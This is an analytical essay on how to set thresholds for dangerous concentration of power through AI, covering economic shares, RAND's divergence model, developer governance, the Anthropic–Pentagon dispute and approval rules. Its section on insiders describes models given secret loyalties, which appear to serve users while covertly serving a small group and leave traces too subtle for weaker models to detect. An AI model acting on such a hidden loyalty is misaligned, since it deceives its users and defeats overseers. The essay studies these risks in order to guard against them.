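Coercion matters most here because a ruler who can force people to do other work doesn't need their consent. Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a society by instructing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Rulers have often forced people to work, but they needed loyal guards to do so. Automated guards would remove that constraint. The workers would still be necessary, but refusing would become much more dangerous for them.

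Partial automation also lets a leader be more selective about whom to employ. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI did 99% of the work on a project that size, 1,300 people would remain. A leader could choose them for their loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. Loyal AI systems could also replace a ruler's inner circle, as Stead and Hobbs warn, even if millions of ordinary jobs remained.

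This objection is convincing, so a threshold set at full independence would come too late. A warning would have to focus on the security forces and the few people able to stop them. It would still have to account for dependence on foreign suppliers. A small country could automate its army with imported chips and rented AI models, but the supplier might then be able to disable the army, leaving the ruler dependent on the supplier instead of on soldiers.

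### Other ways to resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-equipped security services would prevent a revolution, and for saying little about conflict before that stage. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win protection against the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

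These examples show that people will probably resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed against a ruler who no longer needed people's cooperation. Jedlička says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts, and automation would take that power away. Sabotage doesn't depend on the value of anyone's work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced surveillance to let a state predict unrest and stop it early.

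People could also resist with AI of their own. 80,000 Hours suggests that if competition between developers remains strong, the public will have access to ever better models, which could even out differences in what people can do. Foreign governments might also arm or shelter a ruler's opponents. But Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the AI industry and who defend the new order. A ruler with their support would not need to be independent of everyone.

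Resistance is likely to be most effective while armies, ministries and companies still rely on people. The outcome may differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's protections for workers could soften the effects of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would let it manage the technology and the public debate about it. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such measures to provide temporary protection at best, because countries that keep people in these roles could fall behind those that do not.

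## How much of the world economy would one actor have to control?

An actor that no longer needed workers or taxpayers would live on the income from its AI, so a threshold could also be based on the size of that income, usually measured against gross world product. 80,000 Hours puts the largest country at no more than a quarter of gross world product and every company below 1%, and official figures roughly agree. In World Bank data for 2024, the world total is about $111 trillion, and the United States produced about 26% of it at market exchange rates. If output is adjusted for price differences between countries, China has the largest economy, with about a fifth of the total. Anyone who set a threshold near a quarter would first have to choose between the two measures.

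The leading AI laboratories' revenues are far below 1% of world output, at about 0.06% each for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion, according to one unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). Both figures are run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months.

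Even 0.06% is too high, because it is based on revenue. Gross world product adds up *value added*, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms to make it. Suppose a laboratory sells $70 billion of AI services in a year and pays $50 billion to cloud companies and other suppliers. Its value added is $20 billion, or about 0.02% of world output. The cloud companies spend part of what they receive on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia in turn pays TSMC, so adding up all these companies' revenues would count the same chip several times.

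### A line at 1% of world output

The lowest proposed threshold applies to profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any unprecedentedly large profits. The windfall starts at an annual pre-tax profit of about 1% of gross world product, and the donation rises in brackets, like an income tax.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away | Total donation at the top of the bracket, as a share of all profit |
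|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% | 47% |

The report gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It owes $488 billion in total, just under 10% of its profit.

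O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco was in the second bracket, and Apple was at about 0.06%. Apple has since entered that bracket, with a pre-tax profit of about $123 billion in its 2024 financial year, or 0.11% of world output. Its profit would have to be nine times as large to reach 1%. The 1% threshold is therefore a level no company is known to have reached, but nothing in the proposal shows that a company at 1.1% would be dangerous while one at 0.9% would not.

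If a company in the top bracket had profits of 10% of world output and a profit margin of 20%, its revenue would equal half of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues mistakenly treat this as at least half of all the revenue in the world. Total revenue worldwide is much larger than output because inputs like the chip above are counted in several companies' sales, so the company's share would be well under half. The scenario is still extreme, but further from total ownership than it sounds.

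The promise costs a company little as long as a windfall is unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference paper, considers a company with a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488 billion a year for ever. It puts the cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At the paper's stated 10% discount rate, the cost is about $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument. The paper argues that because the expected cost is low, American company law permits directors to sign, since courts judge a decision by its prospects at the time. The same reasoning implies that a company should sign early. Once a windfall looked likely, the promise would be worth hundreds of billions, and shareholders would have a much better case against it.

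The proposal has two weaknesses as a threshold for danger. First, profit is what remains after spending, so a company that put all its income into research and staff could grow very powerful and owe nothing. Second, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could keep their profits artificially low. They suggest market value as an alternative measure because it is harder to push down without angering shareholders.

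The other weakness is that the company keeps most of its profits. One with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away 18% of them and keep the rest, or 8.2% of world output. In 2024 that would have been about $9 trillion, more than the roughly $6.75 trillion the US federal government spent. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a few shareholders could gain lasting power over society, but a donation of this size would mostly relieve poverty and unemployment, and would leave the shareholders with more money than any government has.

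### A line at one half

Forethought argues that an actor with a majority of world output, not compute, could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. It thinks the United States could plausibly rise from a quarter of world output to more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. That figure is right only if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would rise from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75, giving the United States 73% of the total.

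The British precedent is weaker than it looks. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold, so it must have started at no more than an eighth. Its rise shows that a small economy can gain a share far out of proportion to its size, but Britain never had to pass one half, and the rest of the world was much better able to keep it in check.

Forethought also considers how much the leader would lose by refusing to trade. No country can make every kind of product it needs, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought expects this loss to seem small if economies are doubling every year or faster, and thinks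 that just threatening to stop trading might win the leader a trade deal that preserved its lead.

A stronger objection is that AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, German factory owners might keep most of the gain, while a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. The American share of output would therefore depend on competition between American companies as well as on the American lead in AI.

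A lead in output might also be temporary. If growth eventually stops at the limits of technology, Forethought expects slower countries to catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a permanent advantage. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources, since others would see the danger and might race to claim their own.

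### How long would it take to reach half?

The time depends on the ratio between the actor's output and everyone else's. An actor with 25% has one third of what the rest produce, so it must triple relative to them. If its growth rate is ten percentage points a year higher, this takes about 11 years. An actor with 1% has one ninety-ninth of the rest and needs about 46 years at the same advantage. For a starting share *s* and a growth advantage *g*, with growth compounding continuously, the time is

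ln((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ g.

| Starting share of world output | Years to reach half if growth is 3 points faster | 10 points faster | 30 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 247 | 74 | 25 |
| 1% | 153 | 46 | 15 |
| 10% | 73 | 22 | 7 |
| 25% | 37 | 11 | 4 |

A company starting at the present size of an AI laboratory would need to sustain, for decades, a growth advantage with no precedent at that scale. A large country would need a much smaller advantage, but even ten percentage points would be unusual for a leader. The fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, such as Japan and later China, grew by adopting technology that others had developed, while the United States had to invent new technology. If AI made larger economies grow faster, as Forethought supposes, *g* would rise as the economy grew and the times in the table would be shorter. Forethought acknowledges that most economists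 do not expect a significant acceleration.

Forethought thinks it unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would give it nearly all the world's thinking power. It would then have to acquire more physical capital (machines, buildings and vehicles) than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on such things, would not buy a majority.

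The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, but its monopoly on AI might last only months. In a later note, Forethought judges faster doubling more plausible, because the company might already have been through a software intelligence explosion. The company would still have to persuade a government not to intervene while it built up industrial capacity that could produce weapons.

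### When does a lead feed on itself?

The growth advantage in these calculations is an assumption. RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, tries to explain when such an advantage would appear and last. It follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in four quantities:

- the quality of their technology;
- how widely they have deployed AI across the economy;
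- the hardware they have to run it on;
- their ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

The gap in income per person depends on the gaps in technology and deployment. If the leader's technology is three times as good and its deployment doubles the labour it can draw on, its workforce is effectively six times as productive. If capital supplies 30% of output, as RAND assumes, the leader is at first about 3.5 times as rich per person. Once investors have added capital to match, it is six times as rich.

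At the start the leader gets a head start, which then fades. What happens next depends on how the gaps affect one another. When hardware is plentiful, the two that matter are the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z*, both measured in logarithms:

- yearly change in x = a·x + β·z
- yearly change in z = ρ·x + b·z

The numbers *a* and *b* are usually negative, because the follower copies technology and adopts AI itself. β measures how much the leader learns about improving its AI from wider use, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. The lead fades if a + b is below zero and a × b is greater than β × ρ, and otherwise it grows.

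Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 product of *a* and *b*, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap widens without limit, even though technology still leaks to the follower.

RAND calls this the development flywheel. A positive *a* has a more drastic effect, because a technological lead then increases itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. A third route to dominance is possible when hardware is scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more from using it and earn more again. The shortage can therefore protect the leader, although it also slows the leader down.

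### How often did the leader run away?

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. He varied the head start from 3 to 24 months and ran each length with both fast-responding and slow-responding investment. He recorded whether the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's.

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
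|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In every version, the lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs. The remaining runs were technically diverging but had not reached the marker after 20 years, when the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start mostly made the divergence more extreme and hardly changed whether the economies diverged.

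Sytsma's summary for RAND condenses the table to "between 40% and 60%". That range depends on how many runs began with a self-enlarging technological lead, so it is not the probability that a real leader would run away. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, five eighths of which is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with such a lead. According to RAND, 1,942 of these reached the marker, which is more than three quarters of them and 96% of all the runs that reached it. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5%. The model's figure is therefore near 5% for a reader who doubts that AI research will feed on itself and close to 80% for a reader who is sure of it.

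The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on guesses. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automation could speed up software progress several times over. He assumed that half of this progress would count towards the quality of technology and that a quarter of the resulting lead would survive imitation. These assumptions give 0.53, which he rounded down. If only a tenth of the lead survived, the limit would be about 0.2.

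The 100-fold marker is a convention, and RAND found that using a 50-fold marker instead raised the share of runs that reached it by only about one percentage point. A 100-fold gap corresponds to the leader growing about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year for 20 years. The marker measures income per person, so the leader's share of world output also depends on its population. If the leader had 4% of the world's people, as the United States does, and each earned 100 times as much as everyone else, it would produce about 81% of world output. A country with a thousandth of the world's people and the same income advantage would produce only 9%.

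### Could the follower stop it?

RAND also tested two policies the follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial combined limits on the leader's chips and supply chains with measures to slow its research. Ecosystem containment was meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

| Policy at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, self-enlarging technology lead | 100-fold gap avoided, all other cases |
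|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Strong denial almost always worked against a lead built on hardware and income, but weak denial worked in fewer than a third of runs. Against a lead that came from self-improving technology, even strong denial failed in nearly nine runs out of ten, and starting it early raised its success rate only to about a quarter. In Sytsma's summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it, which would give the follower more time.

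RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the cases with self-enlarging technology better than the others, in which strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap. The policy also assumes that the follower has something to withhold, but most countries supply nothing essential to a leader in AI.

Several of the model's assumptions make a runaway lead more likely. In the main version, AI can replace human labour completely, although in an appendix a decisive advantage remains possible even if it can't. The strength of each feedback stays constant however wide the gap becomes. In practice, imitation may become more rewarding as there is more to copy, and RAND notes that this would make the gap large but finite instead of endlessly growing. The model also leaves out allies, third countries and markets dominated by one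 firm, and it assumes that AI systems obey their operators.

### Is a share of output power, or only wealth?

RAND distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from coercive dominance and leaves open whether one would lead to the other. Economic advantage can help an actor gain dominance because income pays for chips, weapons and political influence. But a share of world output gives an actor this power only if the actor can direct it. No one controls the whole 26% that the United States produces. The federal government's spending equals about 6% of world output, and most of that goes to pensions, health care and other commitments that no president can simply cancel.

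Unlike a country, a company has one board that decides how to spend its money. A company with 5% of world output might have more to spend freely than any government, so a reasonable threshold would be much lower for companies than for countries. But a government can tax a company, break it up or seize its data centres, so the company's share of output gives it power only to the extent that it can buy off or outlast that government. Money alone would not be enough while the police and army still answered to someone else.

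Prices also distort share of world output as a measure of control. Suppose a company's AI took over legal work that now costs the world $1 trillion a year and charged $10 billion for it. The company's share of world output would be at most 0.01%, yet courts everywhere might be unable to function without it. If the company raised its price a hundredfold, its share would rise a hundredfold, but it could switch off no more than before. An actor can also be dangerous without selling anything. North Korea produces a tiny fraction of world output, but its nuclear weapons make much richer countries reluctant to attack it.

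A country's share of world output is most informative in the case Forethought describes, where the country no longer needs to trade and can grow faster than everyone else from its own resources. Having half of world output would then matter a great deal. A country with 60% that still needed to trade would depend on the rest of the world for things like chipmaking machines, which would give its suppliers bargaining power.

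## Can AI control be concentrated inside a company with a small market share?

Shares of output, chips or sales are measured for a company as a whole, so even together they don't show whether three people inside it shape what its AI does or thousands do.

Anthropic's market share would not worry competition officials much. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that its Claude models had 32% of sales of large language models to businesses, the largest share. Neither European officials nor American courts would usually treat 32% as dominance or monopoly power, and US merger guidelines would matter only if Anthropic bought a rival with more than about 1.6% of the market. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and the US military fought in two courts over whether the company could decide what its models refuse to do.

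Sales figures also leave out models that a company doesn't sell. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies already use some models without releasing them, and expects access to the best ones to narrow if they become more dangerous or competition weakens. Suppose one company has 60% of sales, and another has 15% but keeps a much stronger model for its own staff. A competition official would watch the first company, although the second has the model that matters most. Market share also doesn't show who the customers are. A company with 2% of the market might sell only to one country's army.

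Automation could then reduce the number of people who control such a system. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. If a developer's unreleased model could do the work of that many people, and ten people had permission to direct it, each would command the equivalent of 150,000 workers.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways insiders at an AI project could use it to seize power. The first, a *secret loyalty*, is a model's hidden commitment to serve a particular person or small group while it appears to serve its users. 80,000 Hours compares such models to human spies. Ministries, banks and armies would install them because they seemed to work normally, and a secretly loyal model that helped build its successors might pass the loyalty on.

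Insiders who gave a company's models a secret loyalty would be hardest to catch if the company was far ahead, because everyone else would have to inspect the models with weaker tools. In 80,000 Hours's Apex AI scenario, the systems that Apex supplies to the government council quietly favour the company, leaving traces too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

With *exclusive access*, a few people keep the most capable system for themselves, while everyone else gets a weaker version or nothing. Those few could use it to plan, persuade or break into computers far more effectively than anyone trying to stop them. This involves no hidden behaviour in the model.

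Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since developers normally use and test a model before they sell it, whereas 80,000 Hours treats secret loyalties as something that may become possible as AI advances. Whether a private lead is dangerous depends on its length and on the pace of progress. Three months of private use is an ordinary product cycle when software improves slowly, but it could be a vast lead during a software intelligence explosion.

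Model audits and strong internal security could help, but 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove these protections once they became inconvenient. How well the protections work therefore depends largely on who can overrule a company's leaders.

### Who formally controls the leading developers?

Anthropic described its voting arrangements in the prospectus it filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its seven co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which will hold a single special share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a majority of the seven decides, so four people can win any general shareholder vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei,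 and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, would need only two of the other five.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

| Who | Formal power | People needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including votes on the remaining directors | 4 of 7 founders |
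| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | 3 of the 5 intended trustees, if they decide by simple majority |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Cannot outvote the founders |

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the board, so it would first have to appoint directors willing to do it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

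The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. If he is right, the trust is a real check on the company, but a weak one when the founders and employees agree.

Other developers concentrate votes in fewer hands. Shares that carry extra votes give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin together a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business.

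All of these rules determine who can choose directors or win a shareholder vote, but not who may change a model's training or use a system before its release. So a founder with 10% of the votes and administrator access could be more dangerous than one with 60% of the votes and no access.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power?

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of them voted to dismiss him, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had the legal right to do this. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

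Soon afterwards, Kantrowitz (2023) asked in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* whether people could trust Anthropic's unusual structure. OpenAI's case is a good reason to ask, because its board had authority only as long as the staff accepted it. A board that cannot dismiss a popular chief executive will struggle to stop one from misusing a model.

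The employees were also a check, though in this case they protected the chief executive. Had he ordered something that most of them found abhorrent, they could have made the same threat against him. That check would be much weaker in a company that had automated its research, because the company could survive a walkout. Automation would therefore strengthen whoever controlled the systems at the time, including a board that wanted to dismiss a popular leader.

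A few people can also merge two developers. Observer reports that Dario Amodei rejected a proposed merger between Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. If the leaders of both companies had agreed, two separate centres of control could have become one before either company's share of sales changed.

### What can a government demand?

A developer's leaders may also have to answer to a government that wants to decide what the model does. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense began when they couldn't agree on a contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon held that no supplier should dictate how it lawfully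 uses technology it has acquired.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.3% of its reported annual revenue rate of $65 billion. The company could have lost much more revenue from customers that also sold to the military.

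The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it won only one. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and ruled for the company on four of its five claims. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

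The Washington ruling depended on Anthropic's control over how its model behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company was willing and able to enforce its contract terms by training the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

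Their reasoning applies even better to secret loyalties than to Anthropic's restrictions, because a buyer who depends on a model also depends on whoever trained it, and Anthropic had at least announced what its model would refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar distinction in her dissent. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

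Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power, which can be read as a warning about either side. Pentagon official Emil Michael welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since voters did not elect Anthropic's founders. But a supplier's refusal may be one of the last obstacles to mass surveillance once a government no longer needs thousands of human analysts to carry it out. The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does, and a government with a compliant legislature can change the law.

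The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a company that refuses its terms, which puts pressure on the next company to accept them, but it does not let the Pentagon force Anthropic to supply a particular model. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

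### What did the companies promise in the White House accord?

Four days after the Washington ruling, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

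- Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company corrects what they find.

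Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

An outside auditor who reports to independent directors would make it harder for one executive to hide a dangerous model. But the accord is aimed mainly at accidents and misbehaving AI. Its stated goal is technology that "behaves as intended", and a model with a secret loyalty would behave as intended by whoever gave it that loyalty. To guard against insiders, an auditor would need to know whose instructions a model follows and who can change them, and the accord doesn't call for either.

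The independence of the board committee also depends on who elects the board. KSL reports that Anthropic already has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Where a founder has a majority of the votes, that founder could replace the directors on such a committee.

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A review tied to release would not cover a model that a company kept for internal use. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal agencies that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027.

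### How many people should have to agree?

The most direct limit on insiders would be to require a minimum number of people to approve any change to a powerful system's training or any use of it outside normal rules. Researchers who study power concentration call this multi-party authorisation.

Suppose a leader needs certain people to approve an abusive order, and each of them would independently approve it with a fixed probability. The table gives the chance that all of them approve.

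| Approval rule | If each person has a 20% chance of agreeing | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20% | 90% |
| Two named people | 4% | 81% |
| Three named people | 0.8% | 73% |
| Five named people | 0.03% | 59% |
| Any three out of twenty | 79% | Almost 100% |

Three independent approvers would stop nearly every abusive order, but three chosen for their loyalty would let most of them through. The last row is worse because a leader who can ask twenty people needs to find only three who are willing. A leader who can dismiss anyone who refuses has much the same freedom. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order.

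A good rule would probably also require many approvals to switch on a dangerous capability but let any one person halt it. If halting required everyone's agreement, a single conspirator could keep a harmful system running.

These are rules of good governance that a bank might adopt to prevent fraud. The objection to calling them thresholds is that none marks the point where control of AI becomes dangerous. One person can control a spam filter without threatening anybody, but twelve people who control a system able to overpower an army might be a serious danger however carefully they vote, because they can conspire. A company can also change its approval rule in an afternoon without telling anyone, but it cannot hide a doubling of its chips as easily.

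The objection is right about the number of approvers alone, which becomes a usable threshold only when combined with a capability. For example, a company might cross the line if it had a model that could do all its AI research and fewer than three independent people could block a change to that model. The choice of three would be somewhat arbitrary, but the difference between one and two is not, because when only one person has to approve a change, nobody else can block it.

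Even then, someone has to decide at which level of decision-making to count people. US nuclear forces require two people to handle or launch a weapon, but the president alone can order its use. A developer could likewise require five engineers to approve every change to a model while its chief executive, or a government department, told them which changes to approve.

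## Should the line be a relative share or an absolute capability?

A *relative* threshold compares an actor with its rivals, for example by whether it has a majority of the world's compute or a lead of several months. An *absolute* threshold describes what an AI system can do, or how much compute its developer used to train it, whether or not rivals have similar systems. A large share of something weak gives an actor little power, so thresholds based on shares can flag actors who pose little danger. Counting the people who can block a change to a model has the same weakness, because the count is useful only if the model could do serious harm.

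### The case for measuring the gap

Whether someone can resist depends on what they have to resist with. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 opposing soldiers and lost around 50. By 1915, the machine guns on the Western Front were much the same, but both sides had them, and neither could break through for years.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) find a similar effect in business. In what they call zero-sum competition, all the value comes from doing better than an opponent. A slightly faster trading algorithm can take nearly all the profit from a tiny price difference, and a slightly better legal argument wins the whole case. They expect the leaders in such fields to keep dominating even if their models are only marginally better.

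Relative thresholds also need less foresight. "More than half" will mean the same in 2035 as it does now, but an absolute threshold requires someone to guess in advance which abilities will be dangerous and how to test for them. OpenAI first published its list of dangerous capability levels in December 2023. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching those levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

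### The case for measuring the level

A monopoly on weak AI is not dangerous. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI may therefore have had 100% of the models of that size for a while. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reported that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By then, several models stronger than GPT-4 had come out.

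A small share of very strong AI could be much more dangerous than a large share of weak AI. To win at Omdurman, Britain only needed more machine guns than the army it faced, not most of the machine guns in the world. Most people and most governments have no frontier AI of their own, so an actor with 5% of the world's AI might be able to overpower them even if it were far behind the leader.

Having better AI than an attacker may not help either when attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

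A simple model combines the two views. Suppose all the AI in the world has a total strength of T, and one actor holds a share s of it. Everyone else has the remaining AI, and they can also resist without AI, through armies, police, courts and strikes. Call the strength of that human resistance H, measured in the same units. If strengths simply add up, the actor can overpower everyone else combined when

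sT > (1 − s)T + H, which is the same as (2s − 1)T > H.

Suppose H, the strength everyone else has without AI, is 100. When the world's AI has a total strength of 10, an actor with 90% of it has 9 units against 101 (the other 1 unit of AI plus H) and loses badly. When the total reaches 1,000, the same 90% share gives the actor 900 units against 200, and it wins.

| Actor's share of the world's AI | Total AI strength needed to overpower everyone combined | Total AI strength needed if the other AI holders stay out |
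|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 1,000 |
| 51% | 5,000 | 196 |
| 60% | 500 | 167 |
| 90% | 125 | 111 |

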